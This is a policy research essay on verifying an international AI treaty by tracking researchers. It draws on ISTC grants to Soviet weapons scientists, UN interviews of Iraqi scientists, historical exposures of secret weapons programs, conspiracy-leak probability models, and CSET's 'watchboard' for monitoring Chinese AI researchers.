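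Even less was known about those who had left. Some institute directors told GAO that about half their staff had gone within two years of the Soviet collapse, though most of these were junior scientists, technicians and support staff. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a Pentagon adviser as saying that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons organization, had emigrated, but that no one knew how many had gone to countries of concern. One former institute director wrote in his memoir that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992.

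Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from emigration to training foreign specialists at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on national security grounds. The National Academies said that one or two spies like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do great damage without moving.

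Over time, the money reached more people who had never worked on weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) covers a separate US Department of Energy program, which made some payments through the ISTC. Of 6,453 people paid on 97 projects, 54 percent did not claim any weapons experience, and 15 percent were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the program helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

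The auditors blamed part of this on poor information. The Russian government refused to supply scientists' resumes, and three officials at American laboratories said Russian law did not allow them to ask about a participant's background. The Energy Department was still measuring its progress against a 1991 estimate of the weapons workforce.

### Russia's withdrawal

President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC in August 2010. Russian officials considered the center's job done because most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died and the state again had money for research. According to WMD Junction, Russian officials and security agencies had also complained that the center was tax-free and worried that it exposed the country to military and commercial espionage. Schweitzer thinks the most decisive factor was probably that nobody in the Russian government would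 take responsibility for the center any longer.

The ISTC's Moscow office closed after 15 July 2015 and its secretariat moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, according to the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. The ISTC went on to manage projects in Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, but it no longer included Russia, which had most of the scientists the center was created for.

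President Trump ordered the United States to leave the ISTC's sister center, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, along with dozens of other bodies (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The ISTC is not on his list.

Both centers depended on a bargain that suited the host governments in the 1990s. Russia put up with foreigners in its weapons institutes while it could not pay the staff itself. If an AI treaty relied on grants, a state could likewise end its cooperation once it no longer needed the money.

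### What Russian scientists said they would do

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) has the best evidence on whether the grants worked. In its survey of 602 physicists, biologists and chemists, about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

Ball gave more detail in a December 2004 lecture, which the Wilson Center summarized in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. The sample came from 20 institutes. Half of the scientists had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied. Among grant recipients, 12 percent were willing to work in one of the four countries, compared with 25 percent of those without grants. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing. Experience of weapons research made no difference.

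Ball reported 21 percent overall, but 12 and 25 percent average 18.5 percent in a sample split evenly between the two groups. She and Gerber may have weighted or grouped the answers differently for the two results. The discrepancy is small compared with the gap between the groups.

The gap does not prove that grants changed anyone's mind. Funders chose whom to support, and scientists who sought Western partners may already have been less attracted to Iran or North Korea. In their conference paper *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball and Gerber report that grants from Russian sources had no such effect. If so, extra income alone does not explain the difference. Contact with Western colleagues may have mattered, or Western funders may have picked a different kind of scientist. The State Department's ISTC program paid for the survey to evaluate its own work.

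Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the survey's researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. It covered scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. Russia's warhead designers might have answered differently.

A scientist willing to consider a job might also never take it. Taking it would require an offer, permission or a way to leave, and a family willing to move. Some respondents may have been expressing anger about their pay, while others may have hidden an interest they thought shameful or dangerous to admit. If a fifth of even 30,000 weapons scientists had been willing to go, that would have been 6,000 people, far more than are publicly known to have gone. So few probably left that an intelligence service watching everyone who expressed willingness would have spent nearly all its effort on people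 who stayed.

Even so, the survey gives some reason to expect scientists to cooperate. Most respondents favored controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, according to the Wilson Center. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a companion study of the same 602 people, found that norms of social responsibility were common but far from universal, and that younger scientists were more inclined to put individual interests first.

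### Questioning scientists in Iraq

Inspectors in Iraq had a legal right to question scientists. Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, required Iraq to name everyone who worked or had worked on its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. Inspectors could interview anyone they wished, in private and at a place they chose, and could take people abroad for interviews, along with their families.

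The Security Council gave inspectors these powers because interviews in the 1990s had produced valuable information, but officials had sometimes sat in, interrupted and intimidated the witnesses. Hans Blix led the UN commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dealt with nuclear weapons. Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002.

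Iraq named about 400 people associated with the programs that Blix covered. On 27 January 2003 he told the Security Council that earlier inspectors had interviewed more than 3,500 such people or knew of them from documents and other sources. Iraq then added about 80 names. Because the inspectors had their own records, they could see at once that Iraq's list was far too short and ask about particular people.

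Getting those people to talk alone was harder. By late January, Blix's commission had asked 11 people for private interviews, and all of them had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the government office that dealt with the inspectors. Blix thought they might want proof that they had said nothing their government would dislike. Three people agreed to private interviews just before he visited Baghdad in early February. By 7 March the commission had asked 38 people and 10 had accepted, seven of them in the previous week.

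ElBaradei's inspectors had held four private interviews by mid-February, with no official minder in the room, but the scientists taped them. A recording could protect a scientist against a false accusation, but the government could also listen to it later, so the interviews were not confidential.

Iraqi scientists had good reason to fear Saddam Hussein's government. In January 2003 the US deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, claimed that Saddam had ordered that any scientist who cooperated in interviews be killed, along with their family. The US government was making the case for war at the time, and much of what it said about Iraqi weapons turned out to be false. But even without such an order, Saddam's long record of torture and executions would have been enough to keep people quiet. Foreign governments can also be a danger to scientists, as the later killings of Iranian nuclear scientists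 showed.

Interviews abroad might have reduced the fear, and Blix told the Council on 7 March that he would soon request some. None took place before the inspectors left on 18 March, two days before the invasion. Blix had doubted the idea from the start, saying his inspectors would not abduct anyone or act as a defection agency. A scientist who left with a spouse and children might still have parents and siblings in Iraq, and it was unclear who would support the family if they could never go home.

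In January 2003 inspectors searched the home of the physicist Faleh Hassan and found some 3,000 pages of documents, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. Hassan complained publicly that an inspector had offered to help him leave Iraq by arranging medical treatment for his wife. ElBaradei later reported that the documents concerned activities and sites his agency already knew about.

Blix described the three February interviews as informative, but the inspectors got most of their information by combining statements with site visits, documents and purchasing records. US officials had claimed that Iraq bought high-strength aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, while Iraqi engineers said the tubes were for rockets. Inspectors checked the engineers' account against designs and purchase records and found nothing that contradicted it. On 7 March ElBaradei reported that, after 218 inspections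 at 141 sites, his agency had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program.

He was right. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. Many of the scientists who denied having a current program had evidently told the truth. Few people in Washington had believed them, because frightened scientists would have denied a real program too.

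Scientists' denials are weaker evidence when fear keeps them from revealing a covert program. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such a program exists and interviews ten scientists who would know about it. If frightened scientists would deny a real program 95 percent of the time, ten denials lower its probability only to 37 percent. If they felt safe enough to deny it only 60 percent of the time, ten denials would lower it to less than 1 percent. This assumes that scientists would always deny a program that didn't exist and that nobody has coached them. Coaching would make their denials weaker evidence.

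Even knowledgeable people who were interviewed could keep a secret for years. Mahdi Obeidi had led Iraq's work on centrifuges for enriching uranium. After the 1991 war, he buried plans and key components in his garden on government orders, and he did not reveal them until after the 2003 invasion. They were left over from an old program but would have helped Iraq restart it.

### How AI researchers differ from nuclear scientists

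Soviet and Iraqi weapons scientists worked for the state. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) could reach thousands of people through a few ministries, but those ministries could also hide people from it. Most frontier AI researchers work for private companies, in both China and the United States. Their governments may not have a complete list of names, so a treaty would need domestic laws requiring companies to supply one.

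Hardware inventories pose a similar difficulty. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers whether AI developers and data-center operators could submit inventories like those that nuclear facilities prepare for the IAEA. It rates this as hard to achieve in the near term, because a central body would need the power to compel companies to report. Companies would probably resist handing over staff lists at least as strongly as hardware inventories, since competitors could use the lists for recruiting.

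Pay would also be a problem. The ISTC could attract senior scientists with about $20 a day because that was several times the local wage. If a treaty put 5,000 AI specialists out of work, paying each of them $300,000 a year would cost governments $1.5 billion annually, and many American researchers would consider that salary a pay cut. Schweitzer puts total international contributions to the ISTC over nearly two decades at more than $1 billion. But AI researchers have much better civilian job prospects than warhead designers did, and many could find work running or adapting models that a treaty still allowed.

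The scarcity of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, gave governments a second form of protection. An unemployed weapons designer who moved to another country could not build a bomb there without it. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Krawec explains that operators of nuclear facilities report the type, quantity, form and location of their material, and inspectors compare these reports with their own measurements.

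Chips give a verifier less protection against an expert who disappears than nuclear material does. Inspectors can count chips, but a chip that runs a permitted service can later be used for a banned experiment. A verifier who lost track of a few experts might still find a frontier training run, but could miss the small experiments that led up to it.

AI knowledge is also much less secret than nuclear weapons knowledge was. Governments classified bomb designs, and after Hiroshima, even Heisenberg's first estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb was badly wrong. AI developers have published many of their methods and some finished models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in their draft treaty. A covert program could start from such a model without recruiting anyone who had built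 it.

The same openness makes many AI researchers easier to identify than Soviet weapons scientists, whose governments had to certify what they had worked on. That advantage would shrink under a treaty that restricted research, because researchers who lawfully changed fields and those who joined a covert program would both stop publishing on frontier AI.

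## Did people give secret weapons programs away?

Insiders exposed several secret weapons programs, but often only after thousands of colleagues had kept quiet for years. Governments found other programs through satellite photographs or suspicious purchases. This matters for an AI treaty because the case for personnel-based verification rests partly on the belief that staff will eventually expose a large secret program.

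The table compares eight well-known cases. The workforce numbers are rough and count different groups. The number for the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, includes construction workers who did not know what they were building. "Years hidden" runs from the start of the work until outsiders had solid evidence of it.

| Program | Approximate workforce | Years hidden | What exposed it | Which came first |
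|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | 125,000 at its peak | 3 from the public, hardly any from Moscow | Soviet spies; missing physics papers | Person |
| Dimona nuclear site (Israel) | 2,700, of whom 150 worked in an underground plant | About 2 for the site, 20 for the plant | American photographs; later a technician, Mordechai Vanunu | Trace |
| Biopreparat (Soviet Union) | 30,000 | 16 | Defection of Vladimir Pasechnik, 1989 | Person |
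| Nuclear weapons (South Africa) | 1,000 in total, at most 300 at once | About 3 | Soviet satellite, 1977 | Trace |
| Uranium enrichment (Iraq) | Several thousand | 9 | A defector, then inspectors, 1991 | Probably person |
| Biological weapons (Iraq) | Probably a few hundred | 10 | Unexplained imports; then Hussein Kamel's defection, 1995 | Trace |
| Natanz enrichment site (Iran) | Unknown | About 2 | An opposition group, 2002 | Disputed |
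| Supposed weapons programs (Iraq, 2003) | No active program | – | False reports from defectors | Person, wrongly |

People provided the first evidence in three of the seven real programs, and physical traces did in another three. Seven famous cases are too few to support a percentage. The two kinds of evidence also usually complemented each other, as when a photograph showed that a building existed and a person explained what went on inside.

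The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 review, concludes that in every known case the United States noticed a foreign nuclear weapons effort relatively early and well before the country had a bomb. Much of that success came from satellites and aircraft. For instance, they found China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test, although analysts expected the plant to start working later than it did.

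International inspectors did worse. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an older inspection system, designed mainly for declared nuclear sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The strongest later systems have had no known major failures, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, so they have rarely been tested.

The National Academies also considered it practically impossible to hide plutonium production, because a reactor is large and gives off heat. Two years later, Israel obtained photographs taken inside a nearly finished reactor in eastern Syria. American satellites had already recorded the building, but Syria had disguised its shape, and analysts had not recognized it as a reactor.

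### Missing papers and Soviet spies

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of someone detecting a secret program by following scientists. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and published the result in an American journal. In early 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded.

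Flerov found no response, and hardly anything else on fission by the leading American researchers. Physicists in the United States had agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers. Flerov concluded that the work had become secret because someone was trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet effort.

Flerov's inference was correct but not conclusive. Many American physicists had moved to radar research, which would also have reduced the number of fission papers. The silence was suspicious because it covered one promising subject and nearly everyone known for working on it. Flerov could not learn from the missing papers how large the project was, where it was, or which methods it used. It is also unclear how much his letter influenced Stalin.

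Soviet intelligence already had better information. Spies in Britain had reported on Allied bomb research in the autumn of 1941, months before Flerov's visit to the library. Others later worked inside the American project. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods of separating uranium and the design of the plutonium bomb. Two spies supplied that design separately, which reassured the Soviets that it was not American disinformation.

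The two most important spies were Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both physicists and communists. Hall was 19 when he offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He said the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it after the war. The project's security officers could not be selective about talent during the war. A covert AI program that needed a few dozen rare specialists might have to take similar risks.

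The Manhattan Project leaked to Moscow almost from the start and still produced a bomb in three years. Germany, which had at least as much reason to want the information, never learned how far the Americans had got. A secret program can therefore leak to one government and remain hidden from another, so the verifier of an AI treaty might not learn of a program even if it leaks.

### Years of silence at Biopreparat and in Iraq

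In the early 1970s, the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning biological weapons. At about the same time, it set up Biopreparat, which developed such weapons behind a civilian front. Biopreparat had some 30,000 employees at dozens of sites. Many did ordinary pharmaceutical work or knew only their own part of the program, but thousands must have understood that they were working on weapons.

Physical evidence appeared in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible. The outbreak pointed to one military laboratory but revealed nothing about Biopreparat.

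Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a business trip to France and described a program far larger than Western governments had suspected. American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

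Iraq hid its enrichment program for about nine years. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used during World War II and then given up. Western analysts were looking mainly for centrifuges. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

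An Iraqi engineer who reached American forces after the war described the electromagnets. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Laboratories reportedly also found telltale uranium particles on the clothes of Western hostages whom Iraq had held at a nuclear site, so the engineer may not have been the first source. In September another defector told Western intelligence where to find 25,000 documents, according to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*.

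Sources disagree about how badly intelligence had failed. The National Academies stress that there was considerable evidence of an Iraqi buildup during the 1980s. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* quotes David Albright and Mark Hibbs, who wrote in 1992 that neither inspectors nor Western intelligence had discovered Iraq's large-scale nuclear activities before the war ended. Both accounts can be right, since it is much easier to suspect a government's intentions than to find its factories. Albright and Hibbs added that Western governments had not pursued their leads aggressively, so a treaty would need someone willing to follow up on what informants reported.

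### What insiders added to existing suspicions

American aircraft photographed the construction site at Dimona in the late 1950s, and by the early 1960s analysts knew it contained a reactor that could make plutonium. American scientists visited about once a year from 1961 to 1969, but the Israelis kept them out of most key areas. The scientists did not find the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium from used fuel.

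Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at that plant, took about 60 photographs and lost his job in 1985. He then traveled to Australia and told his story to the *Sunday Times*, which had nuclear experts check his account before publishing it in October 1986. The experts concluded that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons, several times the earlier estimates. Israeli agents had kidnapped Vanunu in Rome a few days before publication, and he spent 18 years in prison.

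By 1995, UN inspectors were asking why Iraq had imported tons of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. That July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents but denied having put any into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan after a family feud.

Much of the new information came from the government Kamel had left. Iraqi officials could not know what he would reveal, so they admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads, blamed him for the concealment, and led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents at his chicken farm. A defector can force disclosures just by being out of the government's reach. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and Saddam's relatives killed him within days.

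It is harder to tell whether an insider gave Natanz away. An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site in August 2002 but described it as a fuel factory. Independent analysts later used satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant. The group may have had a source among the workers, or an intelligence service that had already found the site by satellite may have told the group about it. Evidence of a secret centrifuge program had been appearing in public since 1995.

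Intelligence services often hide their sources, so a discovery publicly credited to a satellite may have begun with an informant, or the other way around. This alone is a reason to draw only weak conclusions from the last column of the table.

### The false sources of 2003

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some people reported secret weapons programs that did not exist. The most damaging of them was an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed about a hundred reports to the Americans but would not let them question him directly.

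US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about the laboratories in February 2003, citing four sources. Curveball was by far the most important. American intelligence had already labeled another source a fabricator, but the people preparing the speech did not receive that warning. Inspectors found no such laboratories after the invasion. In 2011 Curveball admitted inventing the story and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam.

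Other human sources had been right. The journalist James Risen later reported that in 2002 the CIA had sent about 30 relatives of Iraqi scientists to ask the scientists about their work, and that all of the relatives reported that the programs had ended. The agency did not pass these reports to policymakers. Kamel had also told UN interviewers in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. American officials cited his defection as proof of Iraqi deceit but left out that statement.

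Anyone who receives such reports has to consider how the source's motives might affect them. Curveball wanted asylum, and Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers in a covert AI program and to their families. The offer could persuade a frightened engineer to tell the truth, but it also rewards anyone who can invent a convincing secret project. Having several sources helps little unless they learned the information independently, as the two spies who supplied the plutonium bomb's design did.

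### Programs that nobody discovered

The table includes only real programs that became public. If a state closed a secret program and destroyed the records, historians would have no evidence of it. Suppose states ran 20 similar programs and insiders exposed four. The true rate of exposure would be 20 percent, but a historian who knew of only those four would put it at 100 percent.

Some secret work became known only because the state revealed it. In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that a small group of its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. It had previously refused to let inspectors visit the laser laboratories. South Korea reported the experiment after joining a stricter inspection agreement, and without that agreement the work might still be secret.

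South Korea's experiment involved little equipment and few people, which probably made it easier to hide. A collection of exposed AI programs would have the same bias toward large and careless ones, and it might never include a covert team of 20 good researchers.

A program can also succeed despite being exposed. South Africa built six nuclear weapons after a Soviet satellite had spotted its test site. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, cites the philosopher David Coady's argument that many conspirators need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. If a state needs to hide its researchers only until a model is trained, a whistleblower who comes forward a year later is too late to prevent the violation.

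### A simple model of leaks

If each of N insiders has a yearly chance p of exposing a program, the formula for a single year extends to t years as

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t).

A program with 150 people lasting three years has 450 person-years. If each person has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing the program, the chance of exposure is about 99 percent. If each person's chance is 4 in a million per year, the chance of exposure is about 0.2 percent. The result depends heavily on this yearly chance, which nobody has measured for AI researchers.

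The lower value comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes wanted to show that huge supposed conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have been exposed long ago if they were real. He estimated p from three real scandals by assuming that each had at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out. The three were the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study (in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis), and misleading forensic work at the FBI.

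| Scandal | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes uses a slightly different formula,

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)).

He calculates the chance of at least one leak in a year, then treats that chance as a constant rate of failure. For 150 people over three years, this also gives 0.2 percent at the lower value of p, but about 90 percent instead of 99 percent when p is 1 percent. Unlike in the simpler formula, his rate can never exceed one failure a year, so even a conspiracy of everyone on Earth would have a 37 percent chance of staying secret for its first year.

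Using his lowest value of p, Grimes calculates that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent chance of exposure. His paper became well known as proof that large conspiracies fail, and the model does predict this for hundreds of thousands of people. But it also predicts that a group the size of an AI developer's research team would probably keep its secret for that long.

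Critics found several faults, including a mathematical error. Three days after publication, a reader pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) that some of Grimes's curves showed the probability that a secret had already come out falling as conspirators died. That probability cannot fall, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes agreed, and his *Correction* (2016) replaced the equations for groups that change in size. The error does not affect the calculation for a constant group of 150.

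Another reader objected that three cases could not yield a general value of p when one result was more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That choice was cautious for his purpose, since a low p makes a conspiracy look easier to keep secret. A verifier estimating the chance of a leak needs a realistic value, which the lowest may not be.

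Hagen makes the most thorough criticism. Grimes counted everyone at the National Security Agency, although far fewer people knew about PRISM. If only 300 had known, p would be about 400 in a million, and the chance that a 150-person program leaks within three years would rise from 0.2 to 17 percent. But Hagen also notes that the sample omits undiscovered conspiracies, which makes p look too high. Nobody knows which of these opposing errors is larger.

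Weapons programs give a similarly wide range. Under Grimes's 50 percent assumption, p is about 1.4 in a million for Biopreparat, with 30,000 people over 16 years. It is roughly 230 in a million for Dimona, where the 150 workers in the underground plant kept its secrets from the public for some 20 years. Leaks to a foreign intelligence service may be more common than leaks to the public. At least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, where the staff had grown to about 2,500 by mid-1945. That is on the order of one spy per 1,000 person-years.

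The next table gives the chance of exposure within three years for a few values of p and sizes of program.

| Yearly chance per person | 20 people | 150 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 245 in a million | 1.5% | 10% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 36% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 45% | 99% | Almost 100% |

None of the historical estimates comes near 1 percent. A 150-person program would have an even chance of exposure at a p of about 0.15 percent, or one leak per 650 person-years. A verifier who relied on volunteers alone would have to raise p well above its level in most of these programs.

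The result also depends on how independently people decide whether to talk. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) assumes that leaks are independent and reuses Grimes's 2016 value of p. Suppose instead that the 150 people belong to ten teams, and that each team either keeps quiet or talks as a unit. There are then 30 team-years instead of 450 person-years. If each team has a 1 percent chance of talking each year, the chance of exposure is 26 percent instead of 99 percent.

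Working for the same state makes their choices even less independent. A verifier may not know whether each member of a government's staff has a 1 percent chance of leaking per year or a 4 in a million chance. If both rates seem equally likely, the chance of exposure is about 50 percent. Using the average of the two rates in the formula would give 90 percent, because the formula treats the 150 staff as independent even though they all live under the same police.

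### When people were informative

Larger programs were easier to expose, but by much less than the formula suggests. Biopreparat had 200 times as many employees as Dimona's underground plant and kept its secret for nearly as long. Exposure depends on how many people understand enough to reveal the program. The National Academies expect human sources to be more useful for detecting weapons production than for finding a hidden stockpile, because production needs at least several hundred people while a few can guard a warehouse. Similarly, an AI model takes more people to train than to store. Once training is over, a handful of people could store the model, and most of the potential witnesses would have moved on.

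Most of the important sources had a quarrel with their employer or government, or were loyal to someone else. Hall and Fuchs believed in communism, Vanunu opposed Israel's nuclear policy, and Kamel feared his own relatives. A state can screen its staff for political views, but people change their minds, and a family feud is hard to predict. The National Academies conclude that a cheating government could never be certain of its staff's loyalty.

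The person who talks may also be someone near the program and not a full participant. Hagen reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the whistleblowers in Grimes's three cases had come across wrongdoing where they worked and were not conspirators. In an AI program, such a person might be an engineer at the same company who notices that a colleague's project has far more chips than its stated purpose requires.

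Several insiders revealed secret programs once they were abroad. Pasechnik defected in France, Vanunu spoke to journalists in Australia, and Kamel drove to Jordan. A government can reduce this risk by keeping its specialists at home, as the Soviet Union usually did. AI researchers are used to conferences and jobs abroad, so they would notice a travel ban, and some would resent it. But the ban would also keep them away from foreigners they might have told about a secret program.

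Disaffected people also needed someone who would act on what they said. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist in Grimes's third case, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them. Officials raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until Peter Buxtun's disclosures reached the press in 1972. In both cases, someone spoke up years before the public heard. Whistleblower protection might have shortened those delays. It would have mattered even more to Vanunu, because the newspaper that published his story could not keep him safe.

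The recipient of a report must also be able to check it. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a cloth across a wall and find particles of enriched uranium years after the work has stopped. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs because chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Inspectors could visit a hidden data center if someone reported it. But a person who reported a few secret experiments on ordinary office computers might have no evidence beyond copied files and their own testimony, both of which could be fabricated.

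## How could intelligence services follow AI researchers without a state's consent?

An intelligence service could begin with public records, which show where most AI researchers work and what they have published. It could then use informants, intercepted communications and satellites to investigate the few whose careers had changed suspiciously. None of this requires the watched state's permission. Baker and colleagues therefore treat national intelligence as a separate layer of verification, which one country might operate alone. They call its effectiveness unclear and warn that other countries would find its results hard to check.

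*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a detailed public design for the first stage. It describes a prototype "watchboard", a database with automatic alerts that would warn the US government of Chinese progress toward broadly capable AI. A treaty verifier would follow much the same steps to build a watch list, though the watchboard was not designed for that purpose.

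### Collecting names

The CSET team first described about 30 Chinese organizations, then added Chinese presenters at conferences on artificial general intelligence since 2009, staff of institutes for brain-inspired AI, and authors found through keyword searches of Chinese academic journals. The database linked people to organizations, so analysts could map who had written papers with whom. Hannas and colleagues insist on searching in Chinese because English sources miss most of the useful material.

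Papers are a good starting point because each one gives a name, an employer, a subject, a date and a list of collaborators. But a paper seldom shows who did which part of the work, and it usually appears months after the work ended.

A year later, CSET's follow-up study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, collected 850 papers from 2018 to 2022 with more than 2,000 authors. To save labor, the team recorded only three or four names per paper, which left about 1,760 people. It favored the first author, the corresponding author and the last author, who is often the senior scientist. This method works for studying leading scientists, but it leaves out people in the middle of a long author list, where a verifier might find the engineers who keep a cluster running.

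Patent applications name inventors in industry who rarely write papers. But patent offices usually publish applications only 18 months after filing, and governments can keep sensitive inventions secret. Public code repositories provide information sooner, including who contributed which code and when. An analyst can use them to see that someone works on, for example, software that coordinates thousands of chips. But many contributors use pseudonyms, and frontier developers keep their most valuable code private.

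Intelligence services can use networking profiles and university staff pages to see where researchers work, and job advertisements to see which skills an employer wants. People write their own networking profiles and may leave them unchanged for years. These profiles are also scarcer in China, where LinkedIn closed its last local service in 2023.

MIRI, the Berkeley institute behind the draft agreement, suggests that following a fairly short list of researchers might be enough. It guesses that if the top 500 stopped working on frontier AI, progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. MIRI calls this a gut estimate. Nobody has published a way of identifying the 500.

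### Matching records to people

Next, the service has to decide which records belong to the same person, a step called entity resolution. Chinese names make this hard in English-language sources, because several surnames become "Zhang" in the Latin alphabet and many journals shorten given names to an initial. CSET found English-language papers the hardest part of its study, since the team had to reconstruct each author's Chinese name and employer. Hannas and colleagues used email addresses to confirm where some scientists worked.

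If the software merges two people's records, the wrong person may end up on the list, as could have happened to the pediatric researcher in the DeepSeek data. If it splits one person's record in two, one researcher seems to disappear just as another appears. If such splits affected 3 percent of a 5,000-person list in a year, the service would see 150 false disappearances, about the number of people DeepSeek credited with research and engineering on its V3 model.

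### Learning what is normal

A researcher who stops publishing is suspicious only if similar researchers rarely stop. Suppose a researcher publishes an average of four papers a year, at random times. The chance of a year without any is e^(−4), or 1.8 percent. Among 5,000 such researchers, about 92 would publish nothing in a given year by chance. If they averaged two papers a year, about 677 would. Real papers tend to bunch around conference deadlines, so long gaps are probably more common than these estimates suggest.

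Many researchers have hardly any publication pattern to depart from. Of the 1,760 authors that CSET recorded, only 245 appeared on more than one paper in its dataset. The other 86 percent appeared only once in five years, so a service could infer nothing from their absence the next year. Collecting everything these people had published would give a service more to go on, but junior researchers would still have short records.

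Researchers also stop publishing for ordinary reasons, such as having children, becoming ill, moving into management or joining a company that does not publish. An intelligence service would therefore compare each researcher with others of similar age, field and employer. It would also expect its warnings to come late, because someone who joins a covert program may seem active for another year while journals print papers submitted earlier.

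Hannas and colleagues list about 30 general indicators for the watchboard. Three concern the movement of people: the "disappearance" of significant researchers or lines of research, known researchers gathering in one place, and the recruitment of specialists from abroad. Others include budgets, new buildings, suspicious purchases and concentrations of computing power. The list does not specify how many missing researchers should cause alarm, because the team was not yet trying to measure progress numerically.

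The strongest personnel indicator is probably a whole line of research disappearing from the published literature, since one person may stop publishing for many reasons. Flerov became suspicious in 1942 because a whole field had stopped publishing. Missed conferences are weaker evidence, especially for China, which already restricts some AI researchers' foreign travel.

### What the watchboard found and missed

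Hannas and colleagues tested their methods on Xiamen University in China. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had run an "artificial brain" project there until 2011, and a 2017 survey of such projects had dropped the university from its list. When the CSET team searched again in 2021, it found a new AI institute with unusually many permanent or tenure-track posts, and joint papers with major Chinese developers, including 93 with Tencent and 46 with Huawei. Several members of the old project were still there.

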